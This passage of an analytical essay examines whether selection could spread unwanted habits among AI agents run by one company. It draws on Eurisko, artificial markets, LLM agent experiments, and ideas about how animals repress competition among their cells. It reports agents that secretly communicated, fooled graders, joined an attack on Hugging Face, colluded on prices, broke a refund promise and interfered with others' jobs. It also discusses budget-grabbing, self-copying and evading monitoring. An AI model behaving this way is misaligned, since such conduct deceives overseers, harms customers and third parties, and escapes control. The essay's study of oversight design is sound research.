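This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard written into it. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko deleted that heuristic as one of the first, which solved the problem.

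H59 had one owner, no outside rival and nothing like a wish for power. Its program was producing real results, so overall performance would not have exposed the fault. But Lenat reports nothing about any descendants of H59, so the case is evidence of faulty credit, not of a lineage taking over. The researchers found the fault because they were curious about their best heuristic. A company that automatically promoted its top thousand agents might never examine them closely enough to find a similar fault.

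### Property rules in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to design a system that made this kind of gain impossible. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) introduced the Hayek machine, a population of small programs that buy and sell the right to act on a problem. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) explained the principles behind the machine and tested what happened without them.

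The machine holds one auction after another. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts and collects any resulting reward. It also receives the winning bid in the next auction. A program whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting grant creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it a grant and takes a share of its profits. The machine removes programs whose wealth falls below their initial capital. Wealth therefore determines how many successors a program leaves.

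For example, suppose program A pays 5 for control and moves some blocks into a useful position. Program B then pays A 12 for control, finishes the puzzle and collects a reward of 20. A has made 7 and B has made 8. Now suppose an idle program, C, tries to take a turn between them. C must outbid B, so it pays A 13, does nothing, and sells control to B for 12, losing 1. If the machine had instead divided the reward equally among all active programs, C would have received a third of it despite doing nothing.

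The design has three conditions: everything belongs to some program, programs trade voluntarily, and money is conserved, so whatever one program pays, another receives. If programs also make only profitable trades, a new one can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. Baum and Durdanovic trained their version on puzzles that required it to copy a stack of coloured blocks. It solved nearly all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight blocks.

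Breaking the conditions made the system perform much worse. When programs could create money, they learned to do so without solving the hard problems. When money left the system too fast, the economy collapsed into more or less random programs. Baum and Durdanovic also tried choosing each winner by lottery, with higher bids only improving the odds, so an owner could no longer refuse to sell by outbidding everyone. Those runs never solved puzzles of more than six blocks.

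In these terms, H59 created money, because it received credit without paying any other heuristic for it. Baum and Durdanovic list Eurisko among the systems that did not enforce property rights. They cite Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), which compared markets with biological ecosystems and with Eurisko.

The company could adopt similar rules for its agents' budgets, but some things it values would be hard to sell. An agent that writes enormous logs uses up its reviewers' attention, and an agent that stops asking questions leaves its managers knowing less. Unless someone owns that attention and charges for it, the agent can profit at the company's expense even when every payment is accounted for. Under these rules, agents would also be drawn to whatever outsiders pay for, including things the company would rather not be paid for.

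### Markets of language models

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All agents used the same frozen model and differed only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Rich agents produced modified copies of themselves, and amended versions of failed agents replaced bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the best of the trained populations scored 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent without restrictions, but the mean across runs was 43.9 per cent. Multiplying the agents' rent by ten or their rewards by four lowered the mean by two or three points.

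In one test that bears directly on resource-gathering, Qi and colleagues ran a financial research market whose agents each had one tool, then added a generalist with access to all the tools. The generalist multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks but soon shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between about five and eight agents each. Greater access alone did not let the generalist take over, because specialists did better on the narrow tasks they bid for. This was not an especially hard test of the market, though, because each agent's bid stayed fixed after it entered and the generalist was given its tools instead of having to accumulate them.

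Charging for resources can even select for agents that use too little. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts. Agents earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they also paid 1 unit for each token they produced (a fragment of text about as long as a short word). Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a more profitable agent's prompt.

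Over 25 rounds, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. By the end, prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In a market that fined wrong answers and did not charge for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not distinguishable from chance in ten runs, but the result rules out the idea that rewriting prompts made the agents worse.

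Agents in the token market gained an advantage by going bankrupt later rather than by accumulating wealth. With a starting balance of 1,000, an agent that uses 309 tokens per problem goes bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that uses 160 lasts until its 17th. This difference was enough for a single founder's descendants to make up the whole final population in eight of ten runs. None of the agents knew the market's rules or received any feedback.

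This is the opposite of hoarding, and it suggests that the prices agents face matter more than any general tendency of selection to produce greed. But thrifty agents would not necessarily make a company safer. Explaining a decision and asking for approval both use tokens, so if the company charged for computing power and gave no credit for good conduct, agents would pay more to do either than to stay silent.

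### Gains inside teams and losses between them

The company may allocate budget to teams as well as to individual agents. An agent that takes computing power from its teammates can then gain at their expense while its whole team falls behind. The Price equation can separate these effects by treating selection within teams and between teams as different terms. If successors match the agents they came from,

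$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{cov}(W, Z) + \operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{cov}_{\text{team}}(w, z)\right].$$

Here $W$ is a team's average fitness and $Z$ is the share of its agents with the trait. The first term measures selection between teams. The second is the average, across teams, of the covariance between fitness and the trait within each team. Both terms give larger teams more weight.

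In one example, a team of ten agents has two that grab budget, and another team of ten has eight. Grabbing harms everyone in the team, so each agent's fitness is 2 minus the team's share of grabbers. But a grabber also gains 0.2 in its own fitness.

| | Team with 2 grabbers | Team with 8 grabbers | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors per grabber | 2.0 | 1.4 | – |
| Successors per other agent | 1.8 | 1.2 | – |
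| All successors | 18.4 | 13.6 | 32 |
| Grabbers among them | 4 | 11.2 | 15.2 |
| Grabbers' share before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Grabbers' share after | 21.7% | 82.4% | 47.5% |

The grabbers' share rises within both teams but falls overall, because the team with fewer of them grows faster. The teams have average fitnesses of 1.84 and 1.36, which gives a between-team term of $-0.072$. Within each team, the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$. The sum is $-0.04$, and dividing it by the overall average fitness of 1.6 gives the fall of 2.5 percentage points.

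Suppose the company again gives each team ten places, which many managers would consider fair. The better team no longer grows faster, so only the gains inside teams remain. The overall share becomes the average of 21.7 and 82.4 per cent, or about 52 per cent, which reverses the earlier result even though the agents behave as before.

Letting the better team grow also stops working eventually. If the two teams never exchange members, the grabbers' share falls to about 40 per cent by the sixth round and then climbs, passing 50 per cent again in the 12th. By then nearly all agents belong to the originally better team, where grabbers have been gaining all along. The difference between the teams, which had held the grabbers back, has almost disappeared.

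The outcome also depends on how agents are grouped into teams. If the company filled many teams of ten at random from a population with 50 per cent grabbers, most teams would have similar shares of grabbers. The between-team term would shrink to $-0.02$ and the within-team term would rise to $0.045$. Grabbers would increase to about 51.6 per cent in the first round, even with no limit on the growth of better teams.

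Poultry breeders have the same problem. A hen in a shared cage may lay more eggs than her cage-mates partly because she pecks them and keeps them from food, so breeding from the best individual layers can produce more aggressive hens. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996) reports an experiment in which William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each cage as a group.

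Within a few generations, annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because the hens lived longer. These gains came from a simple change in what the breeder counted, and the breeder was a single owner with no need to outcompete anyone.

Each of Muir's cages held relatives, so the cages differed more from one another and selection between them was stronger. Randomly assembled teams of agents would differ less, which would weaken selection between teams, but the company could increase the differences by filling each team with copies of a single agent. Pooling rewards in this way may still not be worthwhile, because it is hard to tell from a team's score which member did the work.

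### Projects and divisions under one owner

Human firms already select among their own projects. *Fading Memories* (1994), by the Stanford management scholar Robert Burgelman, traces the chipmaker Intel's departure from the memory chips on which it had built its business. Intel divided scarce factory capacity among products according to the profit margin on each silicon wafer. As competition drove down the price of memory chips, this rule moved capacity to microprocessors. Much of the shift had happened before senior managers decided, in the mid-1980s, to leave the main memory business.

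Most people would say the rule selected products well, though no one had chosen the final result. It did so partly because outside customers and rivals set the prices. In a company with no rivals, margins would be a less reliable guide to which divisions deserved a budget. A division could look productive because its customers had no other supplier, and one that sold only to sister divisions would depend on prices set inside the company.

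David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) models how a firm can misallocate capital among its divisions. Division managers in the model can spend time improving their bargaining position instead of doing productive work. Managers of weak divisions give up less by doing this, because their time is worth less to the business. The chief executive then has to offer them something to keep them. A chief executive who owned the firm would pay them in cash, but one who acts for outside investors may prefer to give them a larger capital budget, since the investors bear most of that cost. As a result, weak divisions get too much capital and strong ones too little.

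The bargaining part of Scharfstein and Stein's model does not automatically carry over to AI agents, which may not need a salary or threaten to leave. The layer between owner and division does carry over, because the company's people cannot personally approve a hundred thousand budgets, and an allocator acting for them, whether a person or an AI system, hands out computing power that isn't its own. If persistent requests are easier to grant than to examine, some units will survive because they keep asking, even though their output would not justify keeping them. That would preserve weak units more than it would let one unit take over, and the divisions in the model do not reproduce.

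### Whether automated firms could evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) makes an older objection based on the lack of reproduction. It argues that competition, limited resources and occasional offspring do not make corporations evolve in any important sense. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior people, who cannot divide in two. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA, by contrast, can preserve a gene with a 3 per cent advantage for the 768 generations it may need to spread.

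Bankruptcy leaves more competent firms in business, which Yudkowsky compares to how stars that explode early are less likely to be visible tonight. The surviving stars do not pass their longevity on to new stars. Corporations pass on a little more, since their habits can influence a spin-off. But people design a firm's complicated features, and whether the firm goes bankrupt adds only a few bits of information to that design.

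The heredity part of this objection would not apply to firms made of copyable software, because the company running them could duplicate a whole warehouse business, including the equivalent of its chief executive.

The objection about the number of generations is harder to answer. Copying an automated firm might take minutes, but finding out whether it is profitable takes as long as its customers take to buy things. With one generation per quarter, 768 generations would take 192 years. Judging firms on weekly results would reduce that to just under 15 years, but the evidence would be much noisier. Exact copying also removes variation, as Yudkowsky points out, so something, most likely the agents that run the firms, would have to keep changing them.

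Selection also supplies little information. It supplies at most one bit per generation if the company keeps the better half of its firms each time, and about ten if the company replaces a thousand firms with copies of the best. An elaborate scheme for diverting money from the owner could need hundreds of bits, so a capable agent would almost certainly have to design it.

A simple trait needs far less to spread than a complex one. One reader replied to Yudkowsky with the example of tiny self-copying machines that keep copying until a separate circuit stops them. A single machine without a working circuit could start exponential growth without evolving any complex new structure. The equivalent here might be a business template copied without its spending limit. If the company expands firms according to revenue, that template could soon be widespread. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good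 reason to doubt that firms would evolve intricate strategies within a few years, but it doesn't justify ignoring missing limits or a habit of overspending.

### Trials of agents running businesses

The agents in the first public trials of AI-run businesses showed no natural tendency to hoard resources. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

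In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The business did much better, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The money went to customers in this case, but an agent seeking a larger budget would benefit from an allocator that approves requests so readily.

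Later models were much tougher. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, introduced in November 2025, has several agents run competing vending machines at one simulated location and scores each agent on its own money. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded competitors to coordinate their prices. In the version with a single business, the same model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. It was pursuing the goal it had been given, which was to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

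The owner of several automated firms could produce similar behaviour by scoring each one on its own profit. The firms might agree on prices that benefit them and harm customers, or keep money that the owner would rather spend elsewhere. Neither trial copied the successful agents or removed the failures, so the trials show what an agent will do for money but not whether that behaviour would spread. Andon Labs could test this by starting each new round with the winners' notes and instructions, and comparing the results with parallel rounds in which it chose the notes at random.

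## What running populations of AI agents show

A comparison with randomly chosen notes would matter because a habit can become common among agents for reasons other than selection.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence of selection has to show that a trait varies, is passed on and spreads because its carriers leave more copies. Misbehaviour alone is not enough, because a thousand agents that hoard computing power may all have received the same bad instruction. Self-copying alone is not enough either. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, mentions Anthropic's contained tests of steps towards self-replication and adds that evidence of Darwinian evolution among deployed agents would also have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

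A rising number of unwanted agents doesn't show that selection favours them either. Cadotte imagines coding agents that are allowed to copy themselves, and a few copies that start running outside the authorised environment. Monitoring removes these so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised lineage eventually dies out. Yet their total can keep growing if a growing authorised population keeps producing them. Suppose the company has 100,000 authorised agents and their number increases by 10 per cent a week. Each week, one in a thousand produces an unauthorised copy, and each unauthorised copy leaves half a successor on average. The company would soon have about 167 unauthorised agents for every 100,000 authorised ones, and their number would also rise by 10 per cent a week, even though selection works against them throughout.

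Chance can also make a trait much more common in a small population. In the arithmetic markets that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, every run began with 20 prompts, so each founder's lineage started with 5 per cent of the population. When the software removed and copied agents at random, an average of 6.7 lineages remained after 25 rounds, and the largest held 32 per cent. Any quirk in that founder's prompt could have become about six times as common by chance.

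The market that charged for tokens replaced agents at the same rate, about two per round, but only 1.3 lineages remained on average, and the largest held 93 per cent. Token use also ended far below its level in the random runs. The prompts varied, new agents inherited them, and agents that used fewer tokens left more copies, so this experiment passes the test. The lineages also help to explain why accuracy collapsed even though it had no price in the market. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selection for lower token use also selected for lower accuracy.

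Avida's digital organisms also pass the test, but they aren't much like a developer's working agents, and neither are agents that do sums in a simulated market.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit faults in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Much of what the agents did was meant to mislead the software that graded their work. About 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood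 Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

All of these agents belonged to one developer, and many learned from one another, so the incident is an obvious place to look for selection. The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor then coordinated hundreds of agents. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

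One agent's notes therefore influenced many others, which is a kind of inheritance. But OpenAI's testing software had started the successor regardless of the first agent's work. Inheritance through notes is also unreliable. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what agents lose when a short written account replaces their experience. It used simulated worlds in which the researchers knew what an agent should pass on. All six models lost something. A chain of eight agents, each briefing the next, got about as far as a single agent had after four lives.

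Simple practices spread more easily. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent also invented mailboxes, apparently independently, because the main message list had become too crowded. This time other agents took up the idea, one of them just seven minutes after the mailbox appeared. By the end of 13 July, mailboxes held about 19,500 messages. That day, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and picked up signing from the earlier ones.

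Mailboxes and signatures spread because agents without them adopted them. In the Price equation, this is transmission rather than selection. Nothing in the investigation suggests that OpenAI copied any agent because of what it did on the board.

We could instead treat the practices themselves as the things that multiply, in which case the first mailbox left no copies and the second left many. But imitation can make a practice popular only because it started early, while an equally good one goes unused. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines another group of OpenAI test agents, which wrote to one another on public wikis while looking up statistics. It attributes their collective behaviour to copying and notes that, in people, even a mild tendency to follow others can lock a group into a state that no member would have chosen.

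The agents' situations also explain much of who took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, although these made up only 22 per cent of the evaluation. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join. About 95 per cent of the participants ran on the same internal research model, so selection had no differences in weights to act on among them.

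The agents mostly behaved more like members of a colony than rivals. They shared discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Some risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments whose results would help the others. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left and pressed those agents to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget hesitated and then agreed. Another withdrew because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

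The volunteers may not have been acting out of altruism, since many believed that they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader and only 21 as wanting to help their peers, though the investigators did not check these labels closely. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work together in some settings. Cooperation among copies may be dangerous in itself, but it doesn't show that cooperative agents multiplied. If OpenAI had copied only the agents that completed their own tasks, the volunteers would have left fewer successors.

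### What training had already favoured

Training may have selected for this behaviour before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat. In one case, an agent copied a hidden answer and received a high reward for it. Some agents also improvised ways to communicate when OpenAI had not given them a tool for it, and training then reinforced this behaviour, according to the technical report. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

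This resembles the selection among cognitive patterns that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. Rewards strengthened a tendency that OpenAI did not want, and OpenAI then ran the resulting weights in thousands of instances at once. OpenAI's rivals may have affected how carefully it checked its training, but the rewards would work the same way at a company without rivals.

This evidence doesn't establish that reward caused the trends. OpenAI found them by reviewing transcripts afterwards, and a more capable model might communicate in more elaborate ways even without being rewarded for it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

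On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased an earlier message board. Within two days, agents had built another by a different method. The research model had trained while the earlier board was in use, so its weights may have preserved a tendency to build one after the messages were gone. But the agent that started the main new board seems to have worked out the idea while stuck on its task, and any sufficiently capable agent might have done the same. Repeating the evaluation with a version of the model that had never trained alongside a message board would help show whether the agents inherited the tendency from training or came up with the idea again.

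OpenAI quotes one agent that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and refused to join them, reasoning, "clearly unethical. We won't." The agents' behaviour therefore varied, but nobody has reported whether agents that refused were more or less likely to influence the next model.

### Experiments that imposed selection

Researchers can supply the missing step by writing a rule for who gets copied. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied such a rule to 512 simulated users of AI assistants. Each assistant ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and was told to be either selfish or collective. Before the simulation, each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, first in plain language and then as code, for a total of 9,216.

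In these games, each player's interest conflicts with the group's. In the public goods game, a player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. Everyone receives 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of four, a player gets back only half of the unit it contributes, so it loses 0.5 units by contributing. In a group of 64, it loses about 0.97. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half of the players contribute. In the common resource game, heavy use can permanently destroy the shared resource.

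After each user's assistant had played four games, the user compared results with another user picked at random. The first user then adopted the other's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

where $\pi$ is a user's total reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally successful users copied each other half of the time. A user who had done 0.1 worse copied 52.5 per cent of the time, and one who had done 0.1 better copied 47.5 per cent of the time. If that gap persisted, the better combination would grow from 1 per cent of users to half in a little over 90 generations. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes of model or attitude, and Willis and colleagues did 100 runs for each game and group size.

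| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is zero when the players' total reward is the lowest the game allows and 100 per cent when it is the highest. Selection strongly favoured selfish assistants in large groups, especially those based on GPT-5.4 Mini, which reached 80 per cent of users in the collective risk game. If rewards had not affected copying, the random changes would have kept the two attitudes about equally common on average.

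Small groups protected collective assistants in two of the games. Some groups of four happened to contain only collective assistants, and these groups could do so well that other users copied them. The same selection between groups held back the budget-grabbing agents in the earlier two-team example.

Users copied a model and an attitude, and each imitator then drew a new strategy from the set for that combination. This was still enough inheritance for selection to work. Willis and colleagues supplied the selfish assistants themselves, so the experiment shows which of six combinations spreads but not whether selfishness would arise unprompted. The players could not communicate or recognise one another, and the users had no product loyalty or switching costs. The result could apply to a single owner that scored each agent or automated firm on its own earnings, because the copying rule does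 not depend on who owns the agents.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tried something closer to natural selection. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet lived on a grid where they could gather food, trade, move or attack one another. Every turn used up some of their food, and an agent with none left died. When each turn used 2 units, three or four agents survived 60 turns, and there were 11 or 12 trades. At 5 units, two survived and trades rose to 29. At 7 units, the game ended after 20 turns with one survivor and eight trades. Pasichnyk concluded that moderate hardship produces the most cooperation, but ran most settings only once.

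In a separate game, food was easy to get and agents could reproduce. Eight agents could propose reproduction, and the other eight could accept or refuse. Offspring inherited a blend of their parents' scores for strength, speed and four other attributes, with some mutation. The game was run once and produced three offspring from 17 attempts. No agent attacked another, whereas there were 76 and 85 attacks in the two survival games where food was equally easy to get.

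Neither the survival games nor the reproduction game shows selection for cooperation. In the survival games, agents died but none reproduced, and no strategy passed from one game to the next. In the reproduction game, every agent's decisions came from the same model, and three births are far too few to reveal a trend. The agents probably stopped fighting because the rules had changed, though the grid was also smaller. Pasichnyk counted trades, attacks and survivors, but those counts cannot show whether an inherited attribute helped an agent leave offspring.

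### When groups do worse without selection

Teams of agents can behave worse than single agents even when all their members are the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, since treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

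Teams of agents put less weight on patients' safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, software built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by single agents, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 test patients who had sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

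Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's job. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written statement of the safety requirements together with one agent with the authority to enforce them across the whole system.

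Agents that serve different people can also hinder one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

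A company that replaced single agents with teams might see such results and suspect that careless agents were multiplying. It could check this by restarting a team from its original files. If the problem returns at once, many generations of selection cannot be the cause. If new instructions quickly fix the problem, that also suggests selection is not the cause. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single agent without those instructions succeeded in 84.3 per cent of cases.

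Selection could still favor agents that cooperate poorly. In the shared-budget setting, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Nobody copied the high-scoring agents in this experiment, but a company that did might make interference more common.

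### The study that is missing

No study published by early December 2026 appears to track an inherited trait across several generations of one developer's deployed agents and count the successors of agents with and without it. Such a study would need a record of each agent's lineage and a way to measure the same trait in an agent and its successors. Cadotte considers it uncertain when AI agents will begin to evolve autonomously, and the existing evidence does little to narrow the range of possible dates.

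Part of the measurement problem may be solvable. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, developed a method that compares an agent's skill file before and after an edit and estimates whether the edit strengthened a given trait. It got the direction right for 91.2 per cent of 68 labelled edits that affected how strongly an agent sought sensitive data. The method scores the file's text, though, so a study would also have to check that agents behave as their files suggest.

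The company with a hundred thousand agents could detect even modest selection. In the earlier budget-seeking example, the 10 per cent of agents with the habit left 1.1 successors on average, and the rest left 1. If the number of successors varies about as much as it would under random copying, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 0.01 after one generation, so the true difference of 0.1 would stand out within a week. With only 1,000 agents, the standard error would be about 0.1, and the company would need perhaps nine generations for a good chance of detecting the difference.

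Measurement errors would make the difference harder to detect. If the company mislabelled 9 per cent of agents in each group, only about half of the apparent carriers would have the habit, and the measured difference would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.05. That would still be easy to detect among 100,000 agents.

Such a record would not prove that the habit caused the extra copying, because agents with the habit might have had easier jobs. The company could test this by adding a harmless habit to the memory files of randomly chosen agents and letting managers copy agents as usual, without telling the managers which agents had the habit. If a tenth of its agents had the habit each week, a year of weekly copying would let the company estimate the average effect on the number of successors to within about 0.3 per cent. It could then repeat the experiment in a sandbox with habits it would not want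 in real work, such as asking for more budget or skipping approvals.

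## How one owner can suppress selection, and what it costs

If such an experiment showed that agents gained extra successors by asking for more budget, the company would want to stop the habit from spreading. Animal bodies are a working example of how to do this. Their cells vary, pass on their traits and could multiply at one another's expense, yet in most animals no line of cells ever takes over.

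### How animals limit selection among their cells

Most animals start life as a single cell, so their cells all begin with the same genes, and selection among them can act only on new mutations. Early in development, many animals also set apart the cells that will become eggs or sperm. A skin cell that divides unusually fast may leave more skin cells, but it can't pass its advantage on to the animal's young. The immune system and neighbouring tissue also police cells, stopping or killing many that divide when they shouldn't. Michod (2022) counts a separate reproductive line and the policing of cells among the first true functions of a group as opposed to its members.

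Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinization". The larger individual restricts the reproduction of its parts so severely that they hardly form a Darwinian population any more, even though their distant ancestors evolved as free-living cells.

Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, explains why such restrictions favour cooperation. If the members of a group can't compete with one another, each can gain only by making the whole group do better. For instance, chromosomes come in pairs, and each member of a pair normally has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. Neither can spread at the other's expense, so both leave more copies when the animal has more young.

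In one of Frank's models, each individual has two traits, the effort $a$ that it puts into policing its neighbours and its own competitiveness $z$. Its fitness is

$$w = (1 - ca - dz)\left[\bar{a} + (1-\bar{a})\frac{z}{\bar{z}}\right]\left[1 - (1-\bar{a})\bar{z}\right],$$

where the bars mark averages for the group. The first factor is the individual's vigour after it has paid the costs of policing ($c$) and competing ($d$). The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that a fraction $\bar{a}$ goes to everyone equally, and members get the rest in proportion to their competitiveness. The third is the success of the group, which unrestrained competition lowers.

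Suppose an individual in a large group is 20 per cent more competitive than average. Without policing, it gets 20 per cent more resources than the average member. Policing half of the resources reduces this advantage to 10 per cent, and policing all of them removes it. The company could get the same effect as policing half by dividing half of its computing power equally among agents and the other half according to their results.

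Competition within a group also depends on an individual's relatedness to the group, $r$, which is 1 if all members are identical copies. With no policing and no direct penalty for competing, competitiveness settles at $1-r$, so selection favours no competition among identical copies. Policing can spread from nothing only if $r < 1-c$, because close relatives already restrain themselves and policing, which takes resources, would gain them little. Starting from a single cell therefore prevents much of the competition, and policing deals mainly with the differences that mutation adds later. *Repression of competition favours cooperation* (Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues, 2010) reports experimental support for the general idea from bacteria.

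Of Frank's models, domestication is the closest to a sole developer. In it, a host dominates the smaller organisms living inside it and stops them from competing with each other. If this doesn't directly benefit the host, it may not evolve without some further process, such as competition between groups of related hosts. A company without rivals faces no such competition to eliminate it if its controls are poor, so its managers would have to choose good controls deliberately and keep paying for them.

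Cancer occurs when an animal's controls on its cells fail. A mutation lets a cell ignore the signals to stop dividing, and its descendants multiply even though they may kill the animal. Cadotte notes that chemotherapy can then select for resistance, because it may shrink a tumour but leave drug-tolerant cells that cause a relapse. Philosophers disagree about how far selection explains cancer. *The evolution of failure* answers one sceptic by treating cancer as both a by-product of selection on whole organisms and a process shaped by selection among cells.

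Most cancers die with their host, but the cells of some tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish pass from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages of their own (Rainey 2026, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*). Similarly, an agent lineage that reached computers outside the company could survive even if the company shut down every agent on its own computers.

### Five safeguards and how they fail

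The company could adapt each of these devices to its agents.

| Safeguard | Term of the Price equation it shrinks | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Start every agent from one tested parent | Selection, because agents begin without inherited differences | A habit appears in all agents just after a change of parent |
| Discard memory after each run | Transmission, which turns negative and offsets selection | New agents have the habit more often than the parent did in tests |
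| Keep those who judge agents apart from those who gain by the result | Selection for winning over the judges | The judges' ratings drift away from blind checks |
| Reward teams instead of individuals | Selection within teams | The habit becomes more common inside most teams |
| Forbid agents to start lasting copies | Selection for self-copying | Instances are running that no record accounts for |

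Starting from one parent replaces thousands of small copying decisions with one large one. Suppose 10 per cent of the candidates for the next parent have picked up the budget-seeking habit, and the company's test catches nine in ten of these and passes all the candidates without the habit. The chance that the chosen parent has the habit is $0.01/0.91$, or about 1.1 per cent. But if it does, every agent will have the habit at once. A company that chose a new parent twice a year would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one bad choice in five years, and a company that chose one every week would have a 94 per cent chance. The safeguard therefore works best if the company changes the parent rarely.

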